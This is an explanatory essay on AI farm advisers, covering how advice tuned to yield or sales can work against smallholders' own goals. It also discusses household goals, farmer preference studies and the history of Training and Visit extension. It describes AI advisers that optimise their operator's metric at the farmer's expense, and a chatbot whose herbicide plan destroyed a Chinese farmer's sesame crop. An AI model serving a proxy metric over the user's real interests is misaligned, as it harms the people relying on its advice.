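# When AI farm advice optimises the adviser's metric instead of the farmer's goals

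## Farm advice and the arrival of AI advisers

Agricultural extension is organised advice and training for farmers, usually from a government, an NGO or a company. For most of its history, extension has relied on officers who visit villages, scientists who run demonstration plots, and presenters of farm programmes on radio and television. Software now does part of this work. Decision-support tools help a farmer or adviser choose a planting date or fertilizer rate, and a growing number are AI advisers, which use machine learning or a language model to produce the advice.

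*An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) gives the hypothetical but ordinary example of a farmer in Kenya who has had a bad year. She opens an AI chat app, speaks to it in Kikuyu and photographs the leaves of her maize. The app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a moth whose larvae devastate crops across Africa, but recommends a chemical spray she can't afford. A neighbour who knew how little cash she had might have first suggested crushing the egg masses by hand, which takes hours but no money.

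### Who advises farmers, and how many they reach

Government ministries, universities, NGOs and private agribusinesses all provide extension, in proportions that vary by country. The United States has had a public system since 1914, which links more than 100 universities to county agents. The Netherlands relies largely on private consultants. India has a network of 731 farm science centres, along with call centres and state agricultural universities. In Kenya, the national government sets policy and the counties deliver the service, alongside private providers. The *Kenya Agricultural Sector Extension Policy* (2023), from the Ministry of Agriculture and Livestock Development, describes the country's earlier extension systems as "top-down and prescriptive".

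Most smallholders, who work small plots mostly with family labour, seldom meet an extension officer. India has about 200,000 active public extension officers, who reach 10% of farm households. Pethe puts the ratio there at about one officer to 1,150 farmers, against a recommended one to 750. For Kenya, Pethe gives a ratio of one to about 5,000, against a recommended one to 400.

The Kenyan figure is uncertain. The Standard's *Making agriculture 'cool' again* cites a report of one officer per 1,500 farmers. Part of the gap may come from who is counted as a farmer. Pethe puts the number of public officers at 3,000 to 5,000. At 5,000 farmers each, they would serve 15 to 25 million farmers, which looks more like a count of individuals than of households. The ratio also varies widely between counties. Nation's *How a new agricultural extension policy could transform farming in Nakuru* gives one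 officer per 1,143 or so farmers in Nakuru, while AFAAS's *Strengthening AEAS Delivery in Muranga County* (2024) gives one per 7,950 in Murang'a.

Even the better ratios leave little time for each farm. An officer who visits two farms on each of 250 working days a year would take a little over two years to see 1,150 farmers once, and ten years to see 5,000. According to Pethe, government officers are 22 times more likely to reach large farmers than farmers with less than a hectare, and women, dryland farmers and people in remote areas also get less advice.

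Other advisers fill some of the gap, though some had aims of their own well before chatbots existed. In 2019 about 42% of Indian agricultural households got technical advice from at least one source during the main season, and some of that advice came from shops that sell seed, fertilizer and pesticide. Dealers may know a lot about pests, but their income depends on what farmers buy, so they have a financial reason to recommend spraying.

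### Kinds of AI adviser

AI advisers work in quite different ways, and they differ in where somebody decides what counts as good advice.

One kind of AI adviser joins a crop simulator to an optimiser. The simulator uses equations to model a crop's growth day by day and predict the harvest from the weather, soil, crop variety and farmer's actions. By itself, it only predicts what a given plan would produce. The optimiser is a search program that runs the simulator with many combinations of sowing date, fertilizer and irrigation, scores each simulated season, and returns the plan with the highest score. Someone has to write the scoring formula. If it includes only tonnes per hectare, the optimiser returns the plan with the highest predicted yield, whatever the fertilizer costs.

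Engineers build a recommendation model mainly from records of many fields, what farmers did there and how the crop turned out. The fitted model turns a description of a new field into a recommendation. Beidahuang Information Company runs such a model for the cold farmland of Heilongjiang, in north-east China. Xinhua's *Digital tech, smart gear reshape farming in China's NE granary* (2026) reports that the model analyses soil, weather and crop growth, then generates planting plans and fertilizer prescriptions that vary from place to place. The company's digital map covers about 3.2 million hectares, and drones and remote sensing refresh the crop data every five days. Wang Hao, a manager at the company, told Xinhua that large-scale rollout still faces problems with data and with fitting the technology to local conditions. Those problems would presumably be worse in a smallholder district with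 few soil tests and no harvest records.

The third kind is the chatbot, which is built on a language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to write replies to questions. On its own, a language model composes answers from patterns in that text or from whatever web pages it finds. More careful farm chatbots first search a collection of approved documents and pass the relevant extracts to the model, which writes its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. MahaVISTAAR-AI, a chatbot of the Indian state of Maharashtra, works this way. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) explains that a farmer asks a question by voice or text in the local language. The system translates the question if necessary, searches sources such as research institutes and India's Department of Agriculture, and sends back a short answer for the farmer's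 village or district. It also shows where the information came from.

Real products mix these methods. KATHIR, a platform the state of Kerala is developing, combines satellite images, disease detection from photographs and a chat assistant. *Two forms of critical AI literacy* (Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia, 2026) contrasts an existing chatbot added to an extension app with one built from the ground up on local soil data, climate patterns and indigenous knowledge. The two could look much the same to a farmer, because a chat window reveals little about the system behind it.

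### How many farmers use them

AI advice has an obvious appeal for an overstretched extension service. *Grounding AI in practice* (Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju, 2025) lists the promises of reaching more people, at lower cost and at any hour of the day. The World Bank's undated blog post *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* estimates that tools combining AI with human advice cut the cost of extension from around $5 per farmer per year to under $1.

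By the end of August 2026, a few months after its launch, phone users had downloaded MahaVISTAAR more than 3 million times. That is the largest recent figure for a chatbot that gives crop advice, but downloads do not show whether anyone followed its advice through a season. According to the undated World Bank post, a chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green has reached 460,000 farmers and extension workers in five countries, and Virtual Agronomist, a tool that works through WhatsApp, has served more than 350,000 plots in seven African countries. Kisan e-Mitra, an Indian government chatbot, has handled over 8.2 million queries, but these concern subsidy and welfare payments, so they are weak evidence of demand for crop advice.

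These figures are still small compared with the number of smallholders in the world. In many countries of sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than 10% of farmers use any digital agricultural technology. But governments expect growth. The ministry's *Draft Kenya Agricultural Data, Information and Digital Policy* (2026) describes digital platforms for extension, weather services and market information as expanding at national and county level, though the systems are fragmented and often cannot exchange data. Kpodo (2026), in *Beyond the model*, reports that advisory services are increasingly adopting chatbots and similar tools. The aim one design team chooses could therefore shape the advice that millions of households receive, whereas one extension officer's habits affect a few thousand at most.

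### True advice that is bad for the farmer

Suppose the Kenyan farmer borrows the money and sprays. The spray kills the larvae, and she harvests more maize than she otherwise would have. Anyone who judges the app by yield per hectare would count this as a success. But if the extra maize is worth less than the loan and the interest, she ends the season poorer, even though the advice was true and raised the yield that the adviser's employer measures.

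The adviser's metric is the quantity used to train, judge or pay the adviser. Let M(a) be the value of that metric if the farmer takes action a, and let G(a) be how well the action serves her own goals. An adviser that optimises its metric picks the action a with the highest M(a). The farmer loses out whenever she could have taken another action b with G(b) greater than G(a). If b is what she would have done without any advice, the advice has harmed her. If neither she nor the adviser thought of b, the advice may still have helped, but less than it could have.

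The words "could also have taken" matter too. In Pethe's version of the story, the farmer has no money to spray, so she never does. The adviser searched among actions that she could not take, and the best option it found is worth nothing to her. Adding her budget as a limit on the search would fix this fault, but it would not help a farmer who can raise the money and ends up worse off for spraying.

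In *Guided Agriculture*, Swanson, Curtis and colleagues (2026) call information accurate if it is likely to be correct, and relevant if it applies to the farmer's language, logistics and economic circumstances. The armyworm advice was accurate but, for a farmer without cash, hardly relevant. Even relevant advice may not be enough. A spray can be affordable, on sale in the next village and clearly explained in Kikuyu, and still work against what the household most wants from the season.

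Factually wrong advice is a separate problem, and it damaged a farmer's sesame crop in China in 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* gives the fullest account in English. Mr Wu, 67, farms in Chuzhou, Anhui province. He had used an AI app for about a year, asking about sowing times, spraying and fertilizer. He doubted the answers at first, but they proved useful and he stopped checking them. On 10 July he asked how to clear both weeds and pests from his sesame, and said he wanted to spray by drone. The app gave him a complete plan with two herbicides, haloxyfop-P and fomesafen, and two insecticides. Wu mixed the chemicals and sprayed the whole field. By the next day the seedlings were withering faster than the weeds.

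The area was 150 mu, or 10 hectares, and the estimated loss was about 150,000 yuan. Agricultural technicians explained that fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds in soybean fields and is forbidden on sesame, according to IT之家's *67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), which relays the original Chinese news report. Sesame is itself a broadleaf plant. A customer service representative of the software company said that the AI had no knowledge base of its own and relied on public information from the internet, as The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) also reports. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed which app or model Wu used. A notice at the top of the chat window warned that answers might contain errors, but Wu said he had paid it little attention.

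Wu's case is a poor example of a wrong target, because the plan failed by every standard. Yield fell to almost nothing, which ruined profit and the household's plans for the year. An adviser built only to maximise yield would have had every reason to avoid fomesafen if it had held the right facts. The makers of a general chatbot arguably also aim at the wrong thing, a fluent answer rather than a safe one, but the remedy for Wu's problem is better information, such as a search of approved pesticide labels before the app names a chemical. That search would not have helped the farmer who borrowed for her spray, because the label on her bottle was correct.

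The two failures also differ in how easily farmers notice them. Wu's seedlings died overnight, and technicians could identify the chemical. The Star's *How AI is helping some small-scale farmers weather a changing climate* (2025) quotes Mvalo, a technology specialist discussing a farm chatbot in Malawi, on trust in AI: "If it fails even once, many farmers may never try it again." That puts pressure on developers to remove errors that kill crops. But a farmer whose harvest rises while her income falls sees a healthy field, and she may well blame the price of maize rather than the advice.

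### Goal, proxy and specification

A goal is what the farm household wants from its choices. The Kenyan farmer might want enough maize to last until the next harvest, no debt, and time for other work. These goals are hard to quantify and often compete.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal. Governments have long judged farm advice by yield per hectare, a proxy for a household's food and income. Yield is often a sensible proxy because a family with more maize in store usually eats better, and anyone with a scale and a measured plot can check it. But a higher yield can leave a family worse off, as when a loan for spray costs more than the value of the maize it saves. Seed and pesticide dealers use sales as their metric, which is a worse proxy for the farmer's welfare, though sales and welfare sometimes rise together.

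A specification states what a system should achieve, whether in a formula, training data or instructions. "Find the fertilizer rate that gives the highest simulated yield" is a specification for an optimiser that uses a crop simulator, and anyone who can read the formula can see it. A recommendation model's specification lies partly in its training data, so a model trained on field trials ranked by weight of harvest will tend to recommend whatever produced heavy harvests. A chatbot's specification is even harder to find. The developer may only instruct it to answer from the agriculture ministry's crop guide, but if the agronomists who wrote the guide were trying to raise yields, the chatbot's answers will tend to favour higher yields too, even though the instruction doesn't mention yield.

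## What farmers are trying to achieve

A farming household usually wants several things, and some of them conflict with high yields. A crop guide that favours high yields does no harm if the household needs a high yield most.

### The goals of a farm household

Economists tend to start with net return, the value of the harvest minus the costs. Counting the family's own labour as a cost can change the figure a great deal. Net return matters even to a family that sells very little, because each sack of maize it stores is one it doesn't have to buy. Most farmers want the money to pay for things like school fees, medicine or a better roof.

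Many farmers would also give up some income in an average year to avoid a disastrous one. A family that runs out of food and cash may sell its ox or take a child out of school, and may need years to recover. A neighbour with savings and a brother on a salary can get through the same bad harvest more easily, so the two households could sensibly plant different crops on identical soil.

Farmers also want to save time, because hours spent weeding can't be spent resting, looking after children or earning a wage in town. If most of a family's income comes from that wage, a lower-yielding crop that needs little attention may suit it better than a higher-yielding one that needs a lot.

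The goal of feeding the household overlaps with net return but differs from it. A family may keep growing maize on land where chillies would earn more, because the chilli money may not buy enough maize in the months before harvest, when household stores are empty and food prices often peak.

Some farmers care about looking after their land as well as earning money from it. This is partly to protect their net return over a longer period, since exhausted soil will earn little in ten years. But a farmer may also want to hand the farm on in good condition, or keep a stand of trees that brings in no money.

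Independence is the hardest of these goals to measure. A farmer may turn down a profitable contract because the buyer would dictate what to plant, or avoid a loan because she doesn't want to owe the dealer. Independence also matters in the advice itself. In *Rethinking digital inclusion*, Jones-Garcia, Singaraju and colleagues argue that including farmers in digital advice takes more than access to a usable tool. They are concerned with users' agency in the design and delivery of the advice.

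Large commercial farmers have mixed goals too. A farmer who runs 3,500 cattle with a team of ten in southern New South Wales described hers in a reply to a blog post by the agricultural economist David Pannell. She wrote that profit is important, but that she also judges the business by whether it offers its young staff interesting jobs, its ability to assess risk and adapt, and its effect on the environment.

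### Whose goals?

Members of a farming household can have different goals. Suppose a husband sells the cotton and keeps the proceeds, while his wife grows groundnuts to feed the children and does much of the weeding on both plots. Advice to plant more cotton could raise the household's total income while leaving her with more work and fewer groundnuts.

*Gender, Agricultural Production, and the Theory of the Household* (Christopher Udry, 1996) found signs of such divisions in Burkina Faso. Udry compared plots that men and women in the same household had planted with the same crop in the same year. The women's plots yielded less, largely because they received less labour and fertilizer. The household could have increased its total harvest by moving some of both from the men's plots to the women's. A family with a single shared goal would have had good reason to do so, which suggests that family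 members cared who controlled each harvest.

Researchers who interview only one person per family can miss differences in what its members want. *Modeling farmers preference and willingness to pay for improved climate services*, a study of 1,525 people in Rwanda, surveyed household heads, who may not want the same things as their spouses or grown children. A chatbot has a similar problem because it gets information only from the person using the phone.

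### Asking farmers, offering choices and watching behaviour

The simplest way to learn someone's goals is to ask. A farmer can explain that she wants to be home before her children are back from school, which no harvest record would reveal. But if asked whether income, safety, food and free time matter, most people will say yes to all four, and they may exaggerate their interest in a service if the interviewer seems to be offering it. UC Davis' *Willingness to Pay for Agro-Weather Messages Among Kenyan Farmers* reports that just over half of the farmers surveyed said they would pay for advice based on weather forecasts at one or more of the prices offered. The average was about $0.58 a month, or $7 a year. In practice, farmers might pay much less over time.

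A choice experiment makes people trade one thing against another. The researcher shows a farmer a card with two or three packages, such as a cheap service with soil advice only and a dearer one that adds market prices. The farmer picks one, or neither, then does the same with several more cards. The researcher assumes that each package has a value to the farmer of roughly this form:

U = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ − cp + e

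Here x₁ and x₂ describe the features of the package, p is its price, and e covers everything the researcher can't observe. A computer finds the values of b₁, b₂ and c that best account for the choices people made. Dividing b₁ by c gives the willingness to pay for one unit of x₁. If adding market price information to a package increases its appeal to farmers as much as cutting its fee by $1.50, they value that information at $1.50.

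Researchers can estimate how much of one goal farmers would sacrifice for another without asking them to put a number on their feelings. Scientists at the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT) and KU Leuven ran an experiment of this kind with 792 farming households in northern Nigeria. CIMMYT's *Understanding decision support* reports that households were generally willing to accept somewhat more variable yields for a higher average yield. Those with more resources and less sensitivity to risk would accept more variability, so one fertilizer recommendation could not have suited both groups, even on the same soil. *Farmer preferences for adopting drought-tolerant maize varieties* (Oyetunde-Usman and Shee, 2025) likewise found that 320 Nigerian maize households valued drought tolerance as well as yield.

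The cards are still hypothetical, and they can only reveal preferences about features the researcher included. If no package mentions working hours, the results won't show how much farmers value free time. Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay. A poor farmer may offer 50 cents for a forecast that could save her family's food supply, while a rich one offers $5 for a small convenience. An adviser that ranked its services by what farmers would pay would serve the rich farmer first.

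Researchers can avoid hypothetical questions by offering a real soil test for sale. In one common design, the farmer names the most she would pay for the test, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is at or below her figure, she buys the test at that price. Otherwise she gets nothing. Her figure determines whether she buys but not what she pays, so she gains nothing by naming a false one. Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues (2020), in *The Value of Local Agricultural Information*, used willingness-to-pay trials to value the results of local soil tests and experimental plots in Kenya. They point out that neighbours with similar soil can share such results. One farmer may therefore be willing to pay much less than the information is worth to the village.

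The remaining method is to infer goals from what farmers do. This avoids relying on what farmers say, which may differ from what they do, and computers can do it on a large scale. But behaviour also depends on what people know about and can get. 60 Decibels' *Digital Farmer Services in Nigeria* presents a survey of 1,374 farmers in the 2023–24 season, in which 35% used digital information and advice. Use was highest around planting, at 29%, and fell below 10% later on. In the same survey, 65% of the farmers sold produce, though an engineer who saw only the usage figures might conclude that they cared about growing crops and not much about selling them. Only 4% used digital tools to sell, but only 18% had heard of such tools and 4% had access to them. 60 Decibels suggests that the drop after planting may also reflect supply, because few services offer later help such as price information.

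Differences in farmers' beliefs cause similar confusion. In unpublished work, Pannell collected wool price predictions from a sample of growers and found that the predictions varied strikingly. Two growers who both wanted to maximise profit could have sold at quite different times because they expected different prices. Someone inferring their goals from those sales might have wrongly concluded that one grower was impatient or afraid of risk.

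### Which advice Nigerian farmers value

Some of the most direct evidence on what farmers want from a digital adviser comes from Nigeria. *Try Before You Buy* (Oyinbo, Chamberlin and Maertens, 2026) combined a choice experiment with a randomised trial. Randomly assigned farmers received tailored advice from a decision-support tool free for two years. The researchers then compared what these farmers and a control group would pay for different kinds of advice.

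Control farmers would pay around $1 to $2 a year for each kind of advice, and treated farmers would pay 19% to 85% more, which is less than $4 even at the top of both ranges. The increase was clearest for soil fertility advice and market information. *Try before you buy* (Oyinbo, Chamberlin and Maertens, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported that farmers valued climate advice most. It also called fee-based advice a promising way to help fund extension, whereas the 2026 version stresses that fees would not cover the full cost and that public support may be necessary.

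The results also show that preferences about advice depend on experience. Farmers who had never used tailored soil advice may not have known what it could do, so a survey before launch would have undervalued it. The farmers may have been interested in market information because they expected bigger harvests, which would give them more to sell and more to lose from a bad price.

IFPRI, the International Food Policy Research Institute, has argued more strongly for helping farmers sell. Its November 2026 blog post, *Selling more rather than growing more*, introduces a study that "challenges assumptions about how apps are used". The study is almost certainly the working paper that IFPRI lists as *Selling better rather than growing more*, which combines statistics with interviews or similar evidence to examine a private advisory platform in northern Nigeria. The platform is probably Crop2Cash,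 one of three companies in IFPRI's project *Private sector led digital agricultural extension for smallholder farmers*. GSMA, which funded Crop2Cash, reports in its case study *Cultivating Climate Resilience for Farmers through Digital Technology* (2025) that the company offers a marketplace, financial services and phone advice, some of it from AI.

If farmers do value such a platform mainly for help with selling, yield would be a poor measure of its worth, because a better price or an earlier sale doesn't increase the harvest. But people who sign up for a service with a marketplace and loans may be keener to sell than the average smallholder, so the finding would apply less to families who eat most of what they grow.

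Elsewhere in West Africa, farmers have shown strong interest in insurance and credit as well as advice. *Climate services bundles preferences of smallholder farmers in West Africa* reports a choice experiment with 1,212 farmers in Ghana, Senegal, Mali and Burkina Faso. The most popular bundle, preferred by 45%, combined daily weather forecasts, seed advice and drought insurance, while 22% preferred an option with none of the three. Offering $1,000 in credit made farmers 39% more likely to choose the preferred bundles. Farmers who want insurance and credit along with a forecast are probably worried about a bad year and short of cash, though more than half of those in the experiment did not prefer the most popular bundle. Preferences also varied among the 393 Ethiopian vegetable-growing households in *Heterogeneities in farmers’ preference for advisory services*, who were willing to pay for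 practical private advice.

None of these studies measures goals directly. Willingness to pay reflects what a piece of advice would add to what a farmer already knows, so it can be low for the goal she cares about most. A farmer who has planted maize for thirty years might pay nothing for planting advice, even though her family's food depends on the crop, but pay for market prices because she knows least about them.

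### Poor but efficient

If farmers already make the best use of what they have, an adviser could learn their goals by watching them, and would have little to teach them. The economist Theodore Schultz made the classic argument that they do in *Transforming Traditional Agriculture* (1964). He argued that farmers in traditional communities were poor but efficient, meaning that they wasted very little of the land, labour and tools available to them. Many officials at the time thought instead that custom or laziness held poor farmers back.

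A farmer is "efficient" in this sense when she can't gain by moving resources from one use to another. Suppose an extra day of work adds $2 to the value of her beans but only $1 to the value of her maize. She could gain by moving a day's work from maize to beans. As she keeps doing this, the extra value from beans normally falls and the extra value from maize rises, until no further move helps. Schultz thought traditional farmers had reached this point with nearly all their resources, because they had used the same crops and methods for generations and had plenty of time to find out what worked. He attributed their poverty to the low productivity of those methods. In his view, they needed better seeds, new inputs and schooling, and would gain little from simply rearranging their fields.

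Schultz relied heavily on studies of two places, Panajachel in Guatemala and Senapur in India, which is a narrow basis for a claim about traditional farming in general. His argument also applies only where conditions have stayed much the same for a long time. A farmer facing a new hybrid, a new pest or unfamiliar rains hasn't had generations to learn how to handle them, and AI advisers often deal with these situations.

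In *Assuming that farmers maximise profit* (Pannell Discussions), Pannell makes a more modest case for that assumption. He accepts that risk, leisure, family, social norms and concern for the environment all affect what farmers do. But he estimates, from judgement rather than measurement, that differences in profit account for about 70% of why Australian farmers take up some practices more widely than others. Because profit is easier to calculate than most of the other motives, he regards calculating it as a useful first step in predicting whether a new practice will catch on.

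That is a good reason to use profit in a forecast, but a weaker one for using it to advise a particular family. A forecaster can ignore the farmers who value free time if they make little difference to the overall trend, but an adviser who ignores them gives each of them the wrong advice. An optimiser searches for the most profitable plan, including plans that add a few dollars of profit for a lot more work or risk.

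According to economic theory, many different households should choose the most profitable farm plan if they can freely buy and sell food and labour, borrow, and insure themselves, all at fair prices. They can then spend the money on whatever they want. A family could grow chillies, for example, and use the income to buy maize or hire someone to do the weeding. Smallholders rarely have all these options, so goals such as food and safety affect what they plant. Even perfect markets would not satisfy a farmer's wish to run her own farm.

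### When farmers get it wrong

In *Learning Through Noticing* (2014), Rema Hanna, Sendhil Mullainathan and Joshua Schwartzstein studied experienced seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who tie small pieces of seaweed, called pods, to lines in the sea and harvest them after they have grown. Pod size is important, but the researchers found that most farmers could not say how big their pods were. They had never paid attention to size, though they had definite views on other parts of the work.

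The researchers then ran trials with different pod sizes on farmers' own plots, and found that the sizes farmers were using were far from the best. Taking part in the trials didn't change what farmers did, even though they could see the results. They changed their methods only after the researchers gave them a summary pointing out the link between pod size and returns.

This is a serious problem for Schultz's explanation of why farmers should be efficient. People learn from practice about things they notice, and a farmer who thinks size is irrelevant has no reason to keep track of it, so she may learn nothing about it in another ten years. Schultz was writing about traditional farming, and commercial seaweed farming in Indonesia may be too new to count, since it is only a few decades old. But most farmers who use an AI adviser will also have some fairly new crop, input or market.

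Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2011), in *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, studied a different kind of mistake among maize farmers in western Kenya. Many farmers did not use fertilizer even where it appeared profitable, and often said they had meant to buy some but had run out of money. The researchers arranged for farmers to be offered fertilizer just after harvest, when they had cash. Farmers who accepted paid the normal price immediately and had the fertilizer delivered free when they needed it.

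The offer raised purchases substantially, at least about as much as halving the price later in the season, although free delivery was worth far less than that discount. The researchers explain this by present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate burdens and pleasures. A farmer plans to buy fertilizer next month, puts off the errand, and spends the money in the meantime.

Another explanation is that cash is hard to keep. Relatives ask for help, a child gets sick, and there may be no safe place to save. If so, a farmer who has no fertilizer at planting time hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and buying early protects her money from other claims. Under either explanation, she took the offer willingly, and it helped her do something she already wanted to do.

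### Goals and choices

A farmer's choice depends on her goals, but also on what she believes, notices and can afford. An adviser can therefore respect her goals and still tell her she has chosen poorly. The seaweed farmers wanted a good return and were using the wrong pod size. Telling them so served their goal, but a system that learned their goals by copying their habits might have recorded the wrong pod size as a preference.

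The opposite error is to treat every unexpected choice as ignorance. An adviser that aims at yield will try to correct a farmer who uses little fertilizer, when she may be protecting herself against failed rains or a collapse in the price of maize. One way to find out whether she lacks information is to provide it and see what she does. In *Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance*, Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues did something close to this in Nigeria. Some farmers received general advice, some received site-specific fertilizer recommendations, and some received site-specific recommendations along with information on how much the returns could vary. Only the last group spent significantly more on fertilizer than the farmers who got general advice. Some of their earlier caution presumably came from lacking that information.

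If a farmer understands the odds, believes them, has the money and still rejects the advice, the AI adviser should probably stop trying to persuade her, because she may want something that its calculation left out.

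## What advisers are measured on

A human extension officer often has a reason to keep pressing a farmer who has said no. If supervisors judge officers by how many farmers adopt a practice, a refusal counts as a failure, however good the farmer's reasons. An organisation may also use different metrics at different levels. For example, a ministry can promise parliament higher yields while checking only that its officers made their visits.

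### Reach, adoption, yield, sales and satisfaction

The number of farmers reached is the easiest figure to collect, because an organisation can count visits, training sessions or downloads without going back to look at the crop. Results are much harder to assess because a harvest also depends on weather, prices, credit and what the neighbours say, so officials can rarely tell how much the advice contributed. According to *Agricultural Extension* (Anderson and Feder, 2004), field staff therefore spend time reporting their activities, and senior managers answer mainly for money spent and posts filled. Ramanjaneyulu, in *Rethinking Agricultural Extension*, argues that India's public extension service counts trainings and demonstrations but never checks whether incomes became steadier or soils healthier.

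Reach doesn't measure what happens after an adviser contacts a farmer. In one Indian trial, text messages about a flood-tolerant rice variety changed neither what farmers knew about it nor how many planted it, but the messages would still have counted towards reach.

Adoption, the share of farmers who take up a recommended practice, at least shows that the advice changed something, but not that the practice was worth taking up. J-PAL's *Improving agricultural information and extension services to increase small-scale farmer productivity* (2023) reviews 41 randomised evaluations of farm advice. Many of the programmes raised knowledge and adoption, but only 12 of the 41 studies found gains in yields or profits. Some of the others may have missed real gains, since farm profits are hard to measure. In Uganda, for example, dairy farmers adopted new feeding practices and got more milk, but researchers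 found no meaningful rise in profit and suspected that this was partly due to measurement problems.

Yield measures one result of adoption and leaves out input costs, hours of work, crop prices and the risk of a bad year. The Indonesian seaweed farmers who had the wrong pod size were right to keep their own amount and spacing of seaweed. According to J-PAL, the amount and spacing a local NGO recommended would have increased their yields but reduced their profits.

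A company that judges its advisers by sales doesn't need a survey, because it already records its sales. Sales figures don't show whether the farmer needed the product. They also leave out good advice that costs nothing to follow, such as crushing armyworm eggs by hand.

An advantage of measuring satisfaction is that farmers, as Anderson and Feder point out, are the only people who can easily observe the quality of the service. Asking them can help. In Rwanda, farmer groups that received tools for giving feedback on an input and training service were half as likely to have members leave it in the following year. But farmers' satisfaction can only reflect what they notice. Mr Wu was content with his app for about a year before it killed his sesame. A farmer can tell whether an officer was clear and turned up on time, but she seldom sees what a different plan would have earned her.

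Developers of AI advisers often add a score on a set of test questions, which measures the answers and not the farm.

### How yield became the main standard

Much farm advice begins on a research station, where scientists grow a crop under several treatments and weigh the harvest. Yield is an obvious thing to compare there, because the station pays for the fertilizer and labour and its staff do not depend on the crop for their living.

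The design of the trials made it hard to recommend anything else. Alvarez describes the problem from an economist's side in *Optimizing the process of making farmer recommendations in developing countries*. Suppose a station has ten plots. An agronomist might put a low fertilizer rate on five and a high rate on the other five, which is a good way to test whether the high rate gives more maize. An economist would rather have five different rates on two plots each. That design gives a less certain answer about any one rate, but it shows how the harvest responds as the rate goes up, and roughly where another kilogram of fertilizer stops paying for itself. When Alvarez searched more than twenty years of Florida trials for handbook examples, he found only two or three good ones, so an agronomist who wanted to recommend the most profitable rate would often have lacked the data.

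Governments, meanwhile, measured food production in tonnes. In January 1976 Guatemala's agriculture minister announced a programme to raise production, especially of basic grains, and the national research institute set out to increase the supply without using more land. Farms of under seven hectares grew 55% of the grain. Alvarez's research suggested that these families grew grain mainly to feed themselves, and moved into commercial crops once they had enough food and more land or income. A better maize variety might therefore lead a family to grow the same amount of maize on less land and plant a crop to sell on the rest. Alvarez concluded that grain supply would fall far short of the government's goal, though higher yields could still have suited the farmers quite well.

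Lenders were also interested in production. In Nairobi in 1973, the World Bank's president, Robert McNamara, proposed a rural strategy that emphasised smallholders' productivity. The Bank's development financing grew by over 40% in the next five years, and some of the money went to a new way of organising extension.

### Training and Visit

Daniel Benor, an Israeli extension specialist, designed the Training and Visit system, and he and James Harrison described it in a 1977 manual for the World Bank. They thought existing services wasted their village workers. One worker might have to cover 2,000 or more families while also collecting statistics and helping with family planning. The same worker might answer to several agencies, none of which knew where the worker was on a given day.

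*Sociological Dimensions of Extension Organization* (Cernea, 1981) describes how the new system worked in India. The village worker did only extension work and answered only to the agriculture department. Each worker had 600 to 1,000 families, divided into eight groups, and spent a full day with each group once a fortnight, always on the same day of the week. Each week had four days of visits, a day of training, and a day for field trials, office work and making up missed visits.

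Specialists chose the message for the period and taught it to the workers. The workers passed it to "contact farmers", about a tenth of each group, who would tell their neighbours. Six Indian states planned to serve 22 million farm families this way, through 2.3 million contact farmers and about 38,000 staff.

The timetable was meant to make workers accountable. Farmers knew when to expect a visit, and a supervisor could go to the village on the scheduled day to check that the worker was there. The supervisor couldn't as easily tell whether the message was useful to the farmers, so in practice the system measured visits, even though its aim was to raise yields.

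A standard message also suits some decisions better than others. Advice to plant a particular seed can work across a whole district. In a chapter of Howell's *Training and Visit Extension in Practice* (1988), the economist Derek Byerlee argued that many Asian farmers had already taken that step and now faced harder decisions. Wheat growers on irrigated land in Pakistan commonly bought five inputs, from tubewell water to threshing services, that few had used two decades earlier. A survey of 150 rice farmers in the Philippines recorded 38 different insecticides. Farmers in this position needed to know how to identify a pest and judge whether it was worth treating, which is difficult to teach in a fortnightly message.

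### What the evaluations found

An early study in the Indian state of Haryana found that yields had risen three years after the system began. Later studies in Pakistan and Kenya covered longer periods and found no significant effect. All such comparisons are difficult because new crop varieties and changes in price policy often arrived at the same time as the system.

The most detailed case is Kenya, where earlier studies had estimated very high returns to extension. The World Bank's *Agricultural Extension* (1999) revisited households surveyed in 1982 and 1990, and could not establish any significant benefit to farm productivity or efficiency. One reason is that extension workers mostly weren't visiting farmers. Only 7% of contact farmers, and 2% of all farmers, met an extension worker at least once a month in their own or a neighbour's field. When a lack of funds seriously disrupted field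 work for almost all of 1996, 60% of the contact farmers didn't notice any change.

Farmers who received messages called them useful and applicable, but most had not applied them, which is a good reason to be careful with satisfaction scores. It is less clear what we can conclude about the advice, because the same evaluation found that over 80% of farmers who knew of a given practice had adopted it, even when it was the most complex one. Farmers may have learned the practices they used from somebody else, or the surveys may have defined a recommendation differently in the two questions.

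The evaluators also found that farmers wanted help with complex practices but got help with simple ones. Poorer farmers wanted cheaper techniques, advice on marketing and information about crops that richer farmers didn't grow. Many people said they would pay for extension, but much less than the government was spending on it, and they wanted fewer visits.

Governments dropped Training and Visit mainly because they couldn't afford it. Anderson and Feder say it cost 25% to 40% more than the services it replaced. The World Bank paid the difference, and when its money stopped, budgets went back to their old level and most of the new structures collapsed. Anderson and Feder say the system spread to more than 70 countries between 1975 and 1995, while *The rise and fall of training and visit extension* gives a figure of over 50 between 1975 and 1998.

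This history shows how far a large organisation can drift from its official aim when its staff are held accountable for something else. The evaluators in Kenya looked for higher productivity, the standard the system's supporters had chosen, and didn't find it, so the history doesn't show that yield was the wrong target.

### The case for yield

Yield is difficult to fake because a sack of maize weighs the same no matter who weighs it. To measure profit, someone has to ask a farmer what she paid for seed eight months ago, how many hours her children weeded and what the maize she ate was worth. An adviser who wants good results can inflate the profit by choosing a high price for the crop or counting family labour as free.

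Yield is also a good guide to income for a large class of advice. If the price of the crop is p, the yield per hectare Y and the cost per hectare C, including family labour, then the net return per hectare is:

pY − C

Advice that raises yield without changing costs also raises the net return, as long as the crop price holds. Planting a week earlier or choosing a better variety that costs the same may well do this. These improvements matter most to a family with half a hectare and no prospect of more, because it can't make up for a poor yield by planting a bigger field.

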